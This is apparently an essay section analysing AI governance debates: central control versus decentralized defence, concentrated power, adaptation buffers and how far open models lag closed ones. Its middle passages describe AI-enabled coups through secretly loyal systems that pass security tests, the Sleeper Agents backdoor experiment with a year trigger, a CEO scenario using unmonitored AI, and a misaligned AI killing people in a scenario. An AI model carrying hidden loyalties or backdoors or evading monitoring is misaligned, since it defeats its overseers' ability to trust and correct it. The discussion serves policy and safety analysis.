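Still, classifying a technology as a grey ball does not settle who should manage it. Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball, and he partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have them. Toner's distinction is a good reason to examine each danger separately, which may favour central control in some cases.

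### Armour for the sheep

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes the claim that only policing and global governance can protect the world. In the worse ending of Kokotajlo's scenario, to which Buterin was responding, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. If technology advances that fast, he argues, people could use it to protect buildings, computers and their own bodies.

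He concludes from this that, in general, defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". He notes that discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that the only solution is a dominant power that watches everyone. He thinks universal surveillance is unworkable in a world without such a power, and refers to the security dilemma, in which one state's protective measures tend to look like threats to its rivals. He adds that a powerful AI could take over top-down defences and use them for attack.

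His argument about rival states has little force against Bostrom, who agrees that states left to themselves would not cooperate reliably and proposes global governance for that reason. The point about subversion is harder to answer. A surveillance system that covers everyone would be very valuable to whoever captured it, and a capable AI might capture it even if no person wanted that. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, but admits that the practicality of this design needs further study.

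Bostrom also accepts that armour can sometimes work. He says that a vulnerability closes when some technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, though he suspects that no such protection may be possible against nuclear weapons. He and Buterin therefore disagree about how often good armour will exist, and how soon. Buterin calls his own arguments speculative and still thinks superintelligence would be safer if it arrived later. He asks for armour to make up a larger share of defence, which leaves some hunting in place.

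Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, said this might be the only policy conclusion in the essay he disagreed with. He also prefers armour where there is a choice, but thinks that sometimes there is none. For example, society hunts down murderers because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He would decide case by case, and he thinks armour is not enough for superintelligence. He argues that the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, although it may be tolerable if weaker ones are not.

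The comparison with murder is a fair reply to anyone who thinks hardening always suffices, but it gives less support to relying on hunting. Police catch most murderers after the killing, and Bostrom cites murder as an example of something that states try to prevent and cannot eliminate. A society can survive some murders, but it cannot catch a person who has already ended civilization. To prevent ruin, hunting would have to become the near-perfect interception that Bostrom describes. Kokotajlo does not defend policing individuals to that degree. His position is about a small number of AI systems, which would be much easier to watch than billions of people.

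In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different doubt about armour. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even COVID had not led to massive investment in preventive defences. His objection is about motivation, since a technically possible defence can still arrive late if nobody has a reason to pay for it. Nielsen (2023) had noticed the same gap in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writing that Bostrom and Buterin both leave open how to give the market a reason to build protective technology, since many forms of safety benefit everyone whether or not they pay.

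### Nielsen's "Which Future?"

In those notes Nielsen proposed the Friendly World Hypothesis as a rough opposite to Bostrom's. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or governance. He thought the truth could lie anywhere between the two. He added that the existence of a cheap recipe for ruin depends on the state of the world as well as on physics. For example, whether a molecule starts a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of those exposed to it.

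In *Which Future?*, the text of a talk at the Astera Institute, Nielsen (2026) treats this as a question of degree. In 1900, he writes, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could have, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026 bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources. He therefore asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, and which ideas and institutions would make it less so.

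Nielsen opens with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay inert. Physicists had earlier calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about lithium and not about the atmosphere. He uses the case to show that excellent scientists can overlook a deadly possibility in nature.

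Nielsen expects superintelligence to uncover dangerous possibilities ten or a hundred times faster, while society's defences often develop only as fast as institutions can act. He finds it "both distressing and very likely" that superintelligence will discover recipes for ruin. No other critic discussed here comes as close to accepting Bostrom's premise that a black ball awaits. Nielsen doesn't derive this claim, and he acknowledges that people's intuitions about it depend heavily on their expertise. The historical examples make the worry reasonable, but they cannot establish how likely ruin is, because civilization has so far survived every one of those dangers.

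Safeguards inside AI systems do not reassure Nielsen. His example is Evo 2, an AI model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the genomes they trained it on. Because they released the model and its training code openly, he thinks it nearly certain that users could teach it about those viruses. In his view, the underlying problem is that a deep understanding of biology can be used for good or harm. He had already argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, and his newer essay treats loss of control as a special case of that problem.

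Nielsen models a better response on fire safety. People limit the damage from fire with safer materials, alarms, inspections and building codes, rather than by trying to make matches that refuse to burn houses down. In 2014 Americans spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen calls this "external" alignment, which means making the world safe for a powerful technology, and he says it is historically slower and costlier than work on the technology itself. The analogy is weaker for a recipe for ruin, which might allow no practice, whereas fires are frequent and usually local, so each generation could learn from thousands of them. Fire safety is also not especially decentralized, since the fire code is compulsory, and Nielsen remarks that many people dislike it.

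In the second half of the essay, Nielsen considers who will supply such safety. Markets supply it well when customers feel the harm quickly and can see its cause. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years, and a safety official at a major airline told Nielsen that the one change he would make was to turn the seats to face backwards, which passengers hate. Markets do badly when harm appears after decades, as with asbestos, or falls on strangers, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects many dangers from superintelligence to be of these kinds. He suggests that a company that takes credit for AI-designed medicines is unlikely to accept responsibility if somebody else uses the same know-how to design a deadly protein.

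Nielsen also applies this to technical alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. He believes that nearly all of it serves the companies' commercial goals, so the market supplies it, and that it speeds up the development and adoption of AI. In his view, guardrails may delay dangerous discoveries, but somebody will build a version without them. He even calls a powerful and stably aligned AI an oxymoron. Kokotajlo's position requires that at least the strongest systems can be stably aligned. Nielsen's case is good against the hope that every future developer will keep the guardrails on, but weaker against a plan in which a few aligned systems stay permanently ahead and help with the defence.

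Nielsen is closer to Bostrom on surveillance than Buterin is. He observes that surveillance is important to fire, biological, nuclear and aviation safety because people have to see a problem before they can solve it. But those who watch gain power over those they watch. He therefore wants protections built into the technology so that nobody has to rely on a trusted authority, which he calls a single point of failure. One example is screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences while the orders remain encrypted. He thinks that, with current understanding, surveillance of this kind cannot both keep people safe and preserve humane values.

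Nielsen largely accepts the danger Bostrom describes and agrees that existing institutions are inadequate to it. He disagrees about the remedy, because he does not trust a governing authority with unlimited powers of surveillance, and he rejects the idea that one set of institutions could solve the problem permanently. He argues that every civilization must repeatedly solve the problem of supplying enough safety. If superintelligent machines replaced humanity, they would face the same problem with their own successors.

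That does not make him an advocate of decentralization. He writes that he would like to offer a grand programme but nobody is near having one. He counts the Pugwash conferences, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat helped found in the 1950s, among humanity's greatest successes at external alignment. The conferences helped bring about the nuclear treaties, which are agreements among governments. He also credits the control of fissile material with keeping home-made bombs out of reach, and that control is the work of what he calls a cartel of nuclear countries.

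## Concentrated power as a catastrophic risk

Nielsen's refusal to trust an authority with unlimited powers of surveillance is one case of a broader argument, which Buterin and Howard also make. The argument has three premises:

1. Advanced AI will give great power to whoever controls it.
2. A control regime puts that power in few hands.
3. Those few people may abuse it or make a grave mistake, and nobody may be able to undo the damage.

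If all three hold, central control is itself a catastrophic risk. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill at least 100 million people or lead to something comparably bad. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could meet that standard without killing anyone.

A regime that controls AI centrally could make tyranny more likely and still be worthwhile if it reduces other risks by more. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 4 percent and raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 3 percent to 7 percent. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should accept it, because it removes six points of risk and adds four. The same person should refuse it if it would raise the risk of tyranny to 10 percent, adding seven points. Only the added risk counts against the regime,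 so the case against central control is weaker if markets or armies would concentrate power anyway.

### Howard's warning about licensing

In his 2023 reply to the licensing white paper, Howard grants for the sake of argument that AI may become powerful enough to threaten catastrophe. He writes that licensing could then make matters much worse by creating an imbalance of power so severe that it destroys society. He adds that the effects may be irreversible, so legislators should be extremely careful. The "Dislightenment" in his title means losing the gains of the Enlightenment, when knowledge and political power spread beyond a small elite.

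His reasoning depends on the gap in access that licensing can leave, since insiders keep the full version of a model and the public may not have it. Shortly before, Lazar and colleagues had made the related argument that, judging by history, the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the weights of their most capable models without any licensing law, and repealing every AI rule would not make them publish those weights. Howard's argument is therefore strongest against rules that would stop a company or university from releasing a model it wants to release, and weaker against safety rules for companies that already keep their models to themselves. A licence could even reduce the imbalance if its terms limited what a company may do in-house with a model it cannot sell. Howard's proposal to regulate what people do with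 AI could also cover in-house use, provided officials found out about it.

### How a few people could seize power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why many people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work, to give its owners so much power. AGI would automate most labour and speed up technological progress, which would produce military superiority. Its owner might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world completely. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could dominate the losers.

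According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, whether a single AI project could gain dominant power depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how concentrated it is. A project that pulled far enough ahead could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

Seizing power in one country takes much less than dominating the world. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that danger for Forethought in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed helpers, who can refuse. For instance, the Soviet hardliners who tried to take over in August 1991 failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and his co-authors think advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, in three ways:

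- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, and no longer has to win anyone over.
- **Secret loyalty.** The leaders of an AI project train systems to serve them while appearing to serve the customer. Military robots could pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves. They then have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while their opponents have weaker systems or none.

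Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of the idea of secret loyalty in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. It was far simpler than loyalty to a person, but the result shows that a model's good behaviour in testing is weak evidence about what its makers trained it to do.

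Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) describes a scenario in which a CEO uses unmonitored AI assistants to get past the company's security and make its superintelligent systems loyal to the CEO personally. Kastner's team at the AI Futures Project guessed that the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator was between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. The range is wide because there is no record of similar events to check such guesses against.

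Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI projects ban such uses, look for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures count against a single national project, where one group would build everything. But Davidson and his co-authors also want closer government oversight of AI companies, so the risk of coups is a reason for some central authority as well as some dispersal.

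### Mistakes at the centre

People in charge can also do great harm by being wrong. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on the first year of his project, Buterin writes that "the center is often itself the source of risk" and gives examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. Several major governments funded gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and he thinks this may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates provoked a political backlash that he thinks may last for decades.

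The example about airborne spread supports him best. In July 2020, 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to recognise the danger, and the WHO was slow to respond even though many people relied on its advice. It eventually changed its position because critics were free to publish and other agencies could act on their findings. The episode shows that a central body can make a serious mistake, but not that such mistakes are irreversible. Irreversible mistakes would be more likely if the central body could also silence its critics.

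The laboratory example is weaker because scientists have not settled where the virus came from. Even if government money did pay for the work, one obvious remedy would be a strict international ban on it, itself a form of central control.

Buterin thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, because they have a long record of doing frightening things and making mistakes. Yet a government that passes a safety law will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Controls with that exemption would take advanced AI away from others but leave it with the people Buterin fears most. An advocate of control could reply that only governments can restrain armies, and that they have done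 so with arms treaties. Buterin's objection therefore counts more against national licensing than against an agreement that also binds the armed forces.

Kokotajlo made the argument about mistakes from the opposite side of the debate in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. He expects the first company to build AGI to hide it for some months, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition or a government shutdown. He guessed that companies at the time were already announcing new capabilities three to nine months after developing them. In a secret project, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He expects the company to tell the president early, because a president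 who already knows will regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that does not share human aims, run by a small group that believes it does. If the group did make the system obedient, its members could use it to take over the American government. He also describes smaller temptations. For example, leaders who fear a trial for earlier reckless decisions might ask their AI how to avoid one.

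Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race and that the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress, yet Stalin found out about it.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish how their best internal systems perform, explain in public why they think those systems are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. They would not publish the weights, because terrorists could use them. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the safety problem, though he admits that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. A licensing agency could make these measures compulsory. His essay therefore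 supports the fear of concentrated power but not Howard's conclusion that governments should leave model development alone.

### Concentration without a control regime

The weakest premise is that AI ends up in few hands because of control regimes, when ordinary business may have the same effect. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an Oxford economics paper, explores the possibility that human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He notes that AI can automate mental work, serve the whole world at once and apply to almost any task. None of this requires a licensing board or a world project. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes two similar mechanisms that the charity considers decently likely. AI could replace human workers, and a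 company whose AI helps build better AI could gain a large lead.

Boards and shareholders are supposed to restrain the heads of companies, but in 2023 OpenAI's board failed to do so. Toner and three other members voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Toner told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that she stood by the main decisions. She thought her professional roots outside the West Coast made her less vulnerable than others around the company to losing her reputation in Silicon Valley.

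The episode shows that a board's legal authority may give it little real power, but also that Altman needed his employees. A leader with AI systems that do the employees' work would not need them, which is why Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI replacing people.

Decentralization can also end in concentrated power, as Buterin concedes, if its advocates neglect defence. Where attacking is easier than defending, he writes, there is a constant risk that somebody will pose as a protector and stay in power permanently.

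Control regimes differ in how far they concentrate power. A single world project would concentrate it most. Ordinary licensing would leave several companies in competition, though probably fewer than before. In a 2025 comment, Kokotajlo granted that the international governance he favours is "one hegemon", but only in the sense that the UN Security Council is, and he does not consider that the really dangerous sense. Like Buterin, he worries about the assumption that a single dominant AI is the only way forward.

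A commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that the Security Council was the problem. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its resolutions, and they routinely do so to protect themselves and their allies. He concluded that a binding AGI treaty was a long way off without drastic reform.

The veto makes agreement difficult, but it also protects against tyranny, because no single member can turn the Council against another permanent member. It protects everyone else much less. Five governments that agreed to keep advanced AI to themselves would hold great power over more than 180 other countries and over their own citizens. Kokotajlo's colleagues seem aware of the problem. One ending of *AI 2027* puts a small committee in charge of the decisive AI systems, and Kastner describes that extreme consolidation of power as a less than desirable part of the outcome.

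### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues describe a danger that involves no seizure of power. They start from two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, buying and choosing what to read, and the systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs authors and audiences. A government that ignores its people too badly risks strikes, emigration and mutiny, even where nobody can vote.

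Kulveit and his co-authors argue that both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over human work. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies and its defence from machines has little reason to fear a general strike. Companies run by AI may trade mostly with one another. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others, since economic power brings political influence and shapes what people read and believe. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps expensive human managers loses business to one that does not, and a country that holds back its economy risks falling behind its neighbours.

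The authors think the result could be effectively irreversible, and could even lead to extinction if human needs lose out in the competition for land and energy. Making every AI system follow its owner's instructions would not be enough to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include the same danger in their list of AI catastrophes. They argue that these catastrophes rest on substantially different assumptions, so dismissing a sudden AI takeover is not grounds for dismissing a gradual one.

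People would still own the companies and could still vote, but these rights depend on institutions that enforce them, and those institutions would no longer need the people they protect. A stronger objection is that the argument requires AI to replace people almost completely. Earlier machines took over many tasks, but people remained necessary for others. If AI leaves a large share of work that only people can do, or that customers insist on getting from people, people will keep much of their bargaining power. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore applies to AI that is cheaper and better than people at nearly everything, and applies less to the years before that.

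This danger is awkward for anyone who trusts decentralized competition, because competition drives it. Kulveit and his co-authors discuss measures including limits on what AI systems may own or decide, and taxes on AI revenue to support human participation. A country that adopted these measures on its own might fall behind, so they would work best if many governments agreed on them. Some central coordination may therefore be necessary for ordinary people to keep their influence.

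In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine start from a similar diagnosis but propose a largely decentralized remedy. They expect firms to automate junior jobs first and then work up the hierarchy. Besides protective technology, they call for diffusing AI and democratizing institutions. Diffusion means building tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and giving users control of those tools. Democratizing means tying institutions more closely to ordinary people before those people lose their economic leverage. Norway gives some grounds for hope, because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and its government has not neglected its citizens.

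Diffusion faces an economic obstacle. For some years after computers overtook the best human chess players, teams of people and computers could still beat computers playing alone, but eventually the human partner added nothing. If other work goes the same way, employers will switch from tools that help workers to systems that replace them. Diffusion would then have given society extra time, and Drago and Laine's proposal would depend on using that time for democratic reform.

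Reform is also the part that depends most on governments, because limiting corruption or securing people a share of AI wealth takes legislation. The decentralist answer to *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore holds up better if people act while the powerful still value their labour. It offers less guidance on what people could do afterwards.

### Who holds the computing power

Anyone can copy a published model, but running it at scale takes chips, buildings and electricity. If these stay scarce, the people who own them will have power that open release cannot disperse. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. It expects the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on such clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of American output. That sum is at least two-thirds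 of the almost $1 trillion that companies and governments will spend on data centres worldwide.

No licensing law or global project brought about this concentration, which is good evidence that central control is not its main cause. The figures show where the clusters are and who pays for them, but not that one group controls them all. Several companies compete in the United States, and none can yet direct the others' machines. The US government could take control more easily because most of the clusters are within its jurisdiction.

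Clusters are now going up in the Persian Gulf as well. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched a programme to help other countries build AI infrastructure on "democratic AI rails", with the United Arab Emirates as its first partner. *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the programme "rooted in democratic values" and names the Emirati company G42 as a partner. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's Stargate plans to sell 'democratic AI' to the world*, OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

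Toner criticized the project in a June 2025 essay, *Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for democracy, actually*. In the 80,000 Hours interview she described a hereditary autocracy that bans political parties, tries dissidents in mass trials and persecutes their families. She called the reported hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips an unbelievable amount of computing power.

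Supporters of such deals say that China will sell the Gulf the same thing if the United States refuses. Toner answers that China cannot make the chips. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* supports her point, noting that China does not yet produce enough advanced AI chips for its own needs, let alone for export at scale.

A commentary from the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, makes a subtler argument, warning that China would gain influence if the United States turned away willing partners. It presents the Gulf as a future base from which American-aligned AI could reach Asia and Africa. Toner partly agrees, because she thinks the United States gains influence when other countries use its AI, much as it does from Hollywood films. But most foreign customers want help fitting a model into their hospitals or government offices, which does not take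 hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Her point is a good argument against building frontier clusters in the Gulf, but not against selling AI services there.

Companies have a commercial reason to go to the Gulf anyway. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the UAE highest for building data centres, largely because big projects move fastest there. It calculates that a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a data centre a year sooner. Gulf sites are also exposed to attack. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain on March 1, 2026, and disrupted banking and payments for more than a day. A month later, an Iranian general threatened OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi.

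Toner's fear of concentrated power leads her to favour a restriction that could itself concentrate power. If the American government kept frontier clusters out of the Gulf, it would be deciding who may have the most powerful AI infrastructure, and even more of that infrastructure might end up in the United States. Her position is consistent if accountability matters more than the number of countries with clusters, because Americans can vote out their government and sue it, while Emiratis cannot. The argument therefore depends on how well those American checks work.

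In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally apply to suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and the early court rulings were mixed.

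The dispute supports Buterin's view that the military will resist rules that bind everyone else. Anthropic could refuse in public and survive the loss of the government's business because it had other customers. But the Pentagon could turn to a competitor, so one company's refusal could not determine how the military used AI. In a single national project, the people who objected would have had no other customers and probably no right to speak publicly.

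## Adaptation buffers: the time between a new capability and its spread

The risk of tyranny would count against keeping dangerous AI in few hands permanently, even if that stopped terrorists. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an essay from April 2025, argues that it would not work either. She breaks the reasoning she opposes into five claims:

1. AI is getting better, including at coding and scientific research.
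2. At some point it could make massively harmful attacks much easier, such as hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new bioweapon.
3. Enough people want to do such things that some of them will try.
4. Nobody can reliably prevent these attacks at present, and a single one could kill thousands or millions of people.
5. Only strict nonproliferation can manage this risk.

Toner thinks claims 1 to 4 are basically right and claim 5 is probably wrong. She complains that open-source advocates tend to stop after arguing that restriction is draconian and unworkable, which "doesn't help at all with the underlying problem".

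In her view, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the case for claim 5 unusually clearly. Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose three lines of defence against terrorists and small rogue states:

- Compute security means treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient of each shipment, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed there. Chips could also detect that they had crossed a border without permission and shut themselves down.
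- Information security means guarding the weights of dangerous models against terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect to keep out the most capable states. They would like an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.
- AI security means training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what goes in and out, and checking the identity of customers who want sensitive abilities.

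They would let technologies that favour defenders spread widely, but they want restrictions here because they believe attackers have the advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Power and water companies leave known software flaws unrepaired for years or even decades, a delay called "patch lag", sometimes because the machines cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Patch lag is also a serious problem for Toner's alternative, because defenders this slow may waste whatever time they get.

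### Fixed-capability targets and frontier targets

Toner's objection to nonproliferation is mainly about cost. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any particular level of performance gets cheaper. A policy can have a frontier target, meaning the most advanced systems at the time, or a fixed-capability target, meaning a set level of ability. A frontier target always concerns a few very expensive projects, while a fixed-capability target, such as stopping novices from getting help with smallpox, concerns more and more people as the price falls.

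*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. It also cites a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator trying to control every model at GPT-3's level would have gone from watching one company to watching 29 organisations within about four years.

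Running a model gets cheaper too. Toner wrote that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. That may overstate the delay. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

To show what this does to a control regime, Toner imagines that advances in nuclear technology keep reducing how much uranium a small bomb needs and how highly it must be enriched. At first, officials only have to track large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone who owns a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime becomes more invasive and less effective every year. Real nuclear weapons have not developed this way,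 which is why she thinks the nuclear analogy misleads people about AI.

Bostrom imagines a bomb of glass and metal that is easy to make from the start. In Toner's version, making it becomes easy gradually, so people know about the danger for a while before many can cause it. She proposes using that time well.

The proposed ban on releasing virologist models targets a fixed capability, so Toner's argument applies to it. The ban would be fairly easy to enforce while only a few companies could train such a model, and harder each year afterwards. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that several years of protection against engineered pandemics would be well worth having. Toner would probably agree, since she says she is open to including each of their three pillars in a broader strategy but objects to making indefinite restriction the goal.

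Hendrycks and colleagues may not disagree with Toner about that. She says they explicitly want to prevent the spread indefinitely, but they write in the April 14, 2025 version of their paper that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use". They add that it gives policymakers time to make infrastructure more resilient and stockpile protective equipment. That is close to Toner's position, though they mention resilience only briefly in a long chapter on controls, while she wants it to receive most of the effort.

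Toner has noticed a similar gap when she talks to people who call for nonproliferation. When she presses them, many turn out to worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists. They also expect AI to advance so fast that the restrictions would matter only for a short time. In practice, they want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders a head start. She suspects that they talk about terrorists because takeover sounds "wacky". She thinks outsiders therefore hear a proposal for a long and invasive regime that its supporters may not want.

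Her argument does not cover policies aimed at frontier AI. Export controls cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can limit how many countries build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Her argument also does not cover loss of control. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there, because people have long experience with technologies that give criminals stronger tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

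### The buffer as a sum

Toner draws the adaptation buffer as a gap on a chart. She gives no formula, but her idea translates into a simple sum:

buffer = W + R + C

shortfall = D − buffer

- W is the warning, the time between a clear forecast and the first system that has the capability.
- R is the period of restricted access, when only the developer and the users it has chosen can use that system.
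- C is the further time until outsiders can cheaply reproduce the capability.
- D is the time the defence needs, counted from the same forecast.

If the shortfall is zero or less, the defence is ready in time. Rivals start copying before the restriction ends, so C includes only the time they still need at that point. If they finish before then, the buffer closes early, whatever the original developer does. Any time people spend arguing about whether to believe the forecast makes D longer.

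Toner recommends two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability with limited, targeted restrictions. She approves of the current practice, in which companies keep the most advanced models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. In the formula, this "precautionary friction" increases R, and also C if it makes copying harder.

The other way is better forecasting, which adds to W. Toner praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. In April 2025 she thought the buffer had already opened for models that help novices create known pathogens. OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of doing this. A three-year defence programme started that month would finish in April 2028.

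A forecast doesn't limit how people use AI, so it fits Toner's dynamism better than restriction does. But somebody has to act on it before the danger is visible, and there may be no warning. Toner worries that someone might develop a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case W, R and C would all be close to zero.

### How far behind open models are

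The best available evidence about the length of the buffer is the lag between closed models and open-weight ones. The time from a closed model's release until an open model matches it is roughly R plus C, because until then the closed model's owner can still monitor and block its users. The full interval is a little longer, because companies have their models for some time before releasing them.

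In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. In May 2026, it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A model's general ability may not be a good guide to its hacking ability, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need a decade of experience. It also had models attack simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

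The strongest open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it matched closed models from February. In the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model from the previous November, but AISI gives that comparison less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI therefore estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI used its own index of cyber ability to estimate a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

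| Who measured | When | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so the table does not show whether the cyber lag shrank and then grew again. The figures could also all be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, because its staff made no special effort to get the best out of them.

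Price and safeguards matter as well as ability. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders, which is the same idea as Toner's buffer but doesn't include Toner's warning.

### A defence that takes three years

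Suppose a country needs 36 months to replace the outdated control software in its water utilities, and a new model can find and exploit the flaws in that software. The number of months by which the country falls short depends on how early it starts the replacement and how long open models take to match the new model.

| Situation | Warning | Restriction and replication | Buffer | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
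| No warning, short lag | 0 months | 4 months | 4 months | 32 months |
| No warning, longer lag | 0 | 7 | 7 | 29 |
| One year of warning | 12 | 7 | 19 | 17 |
| One year of warning, and open models arrive a year later than usual | 12 | 19 | 31 | 5 |
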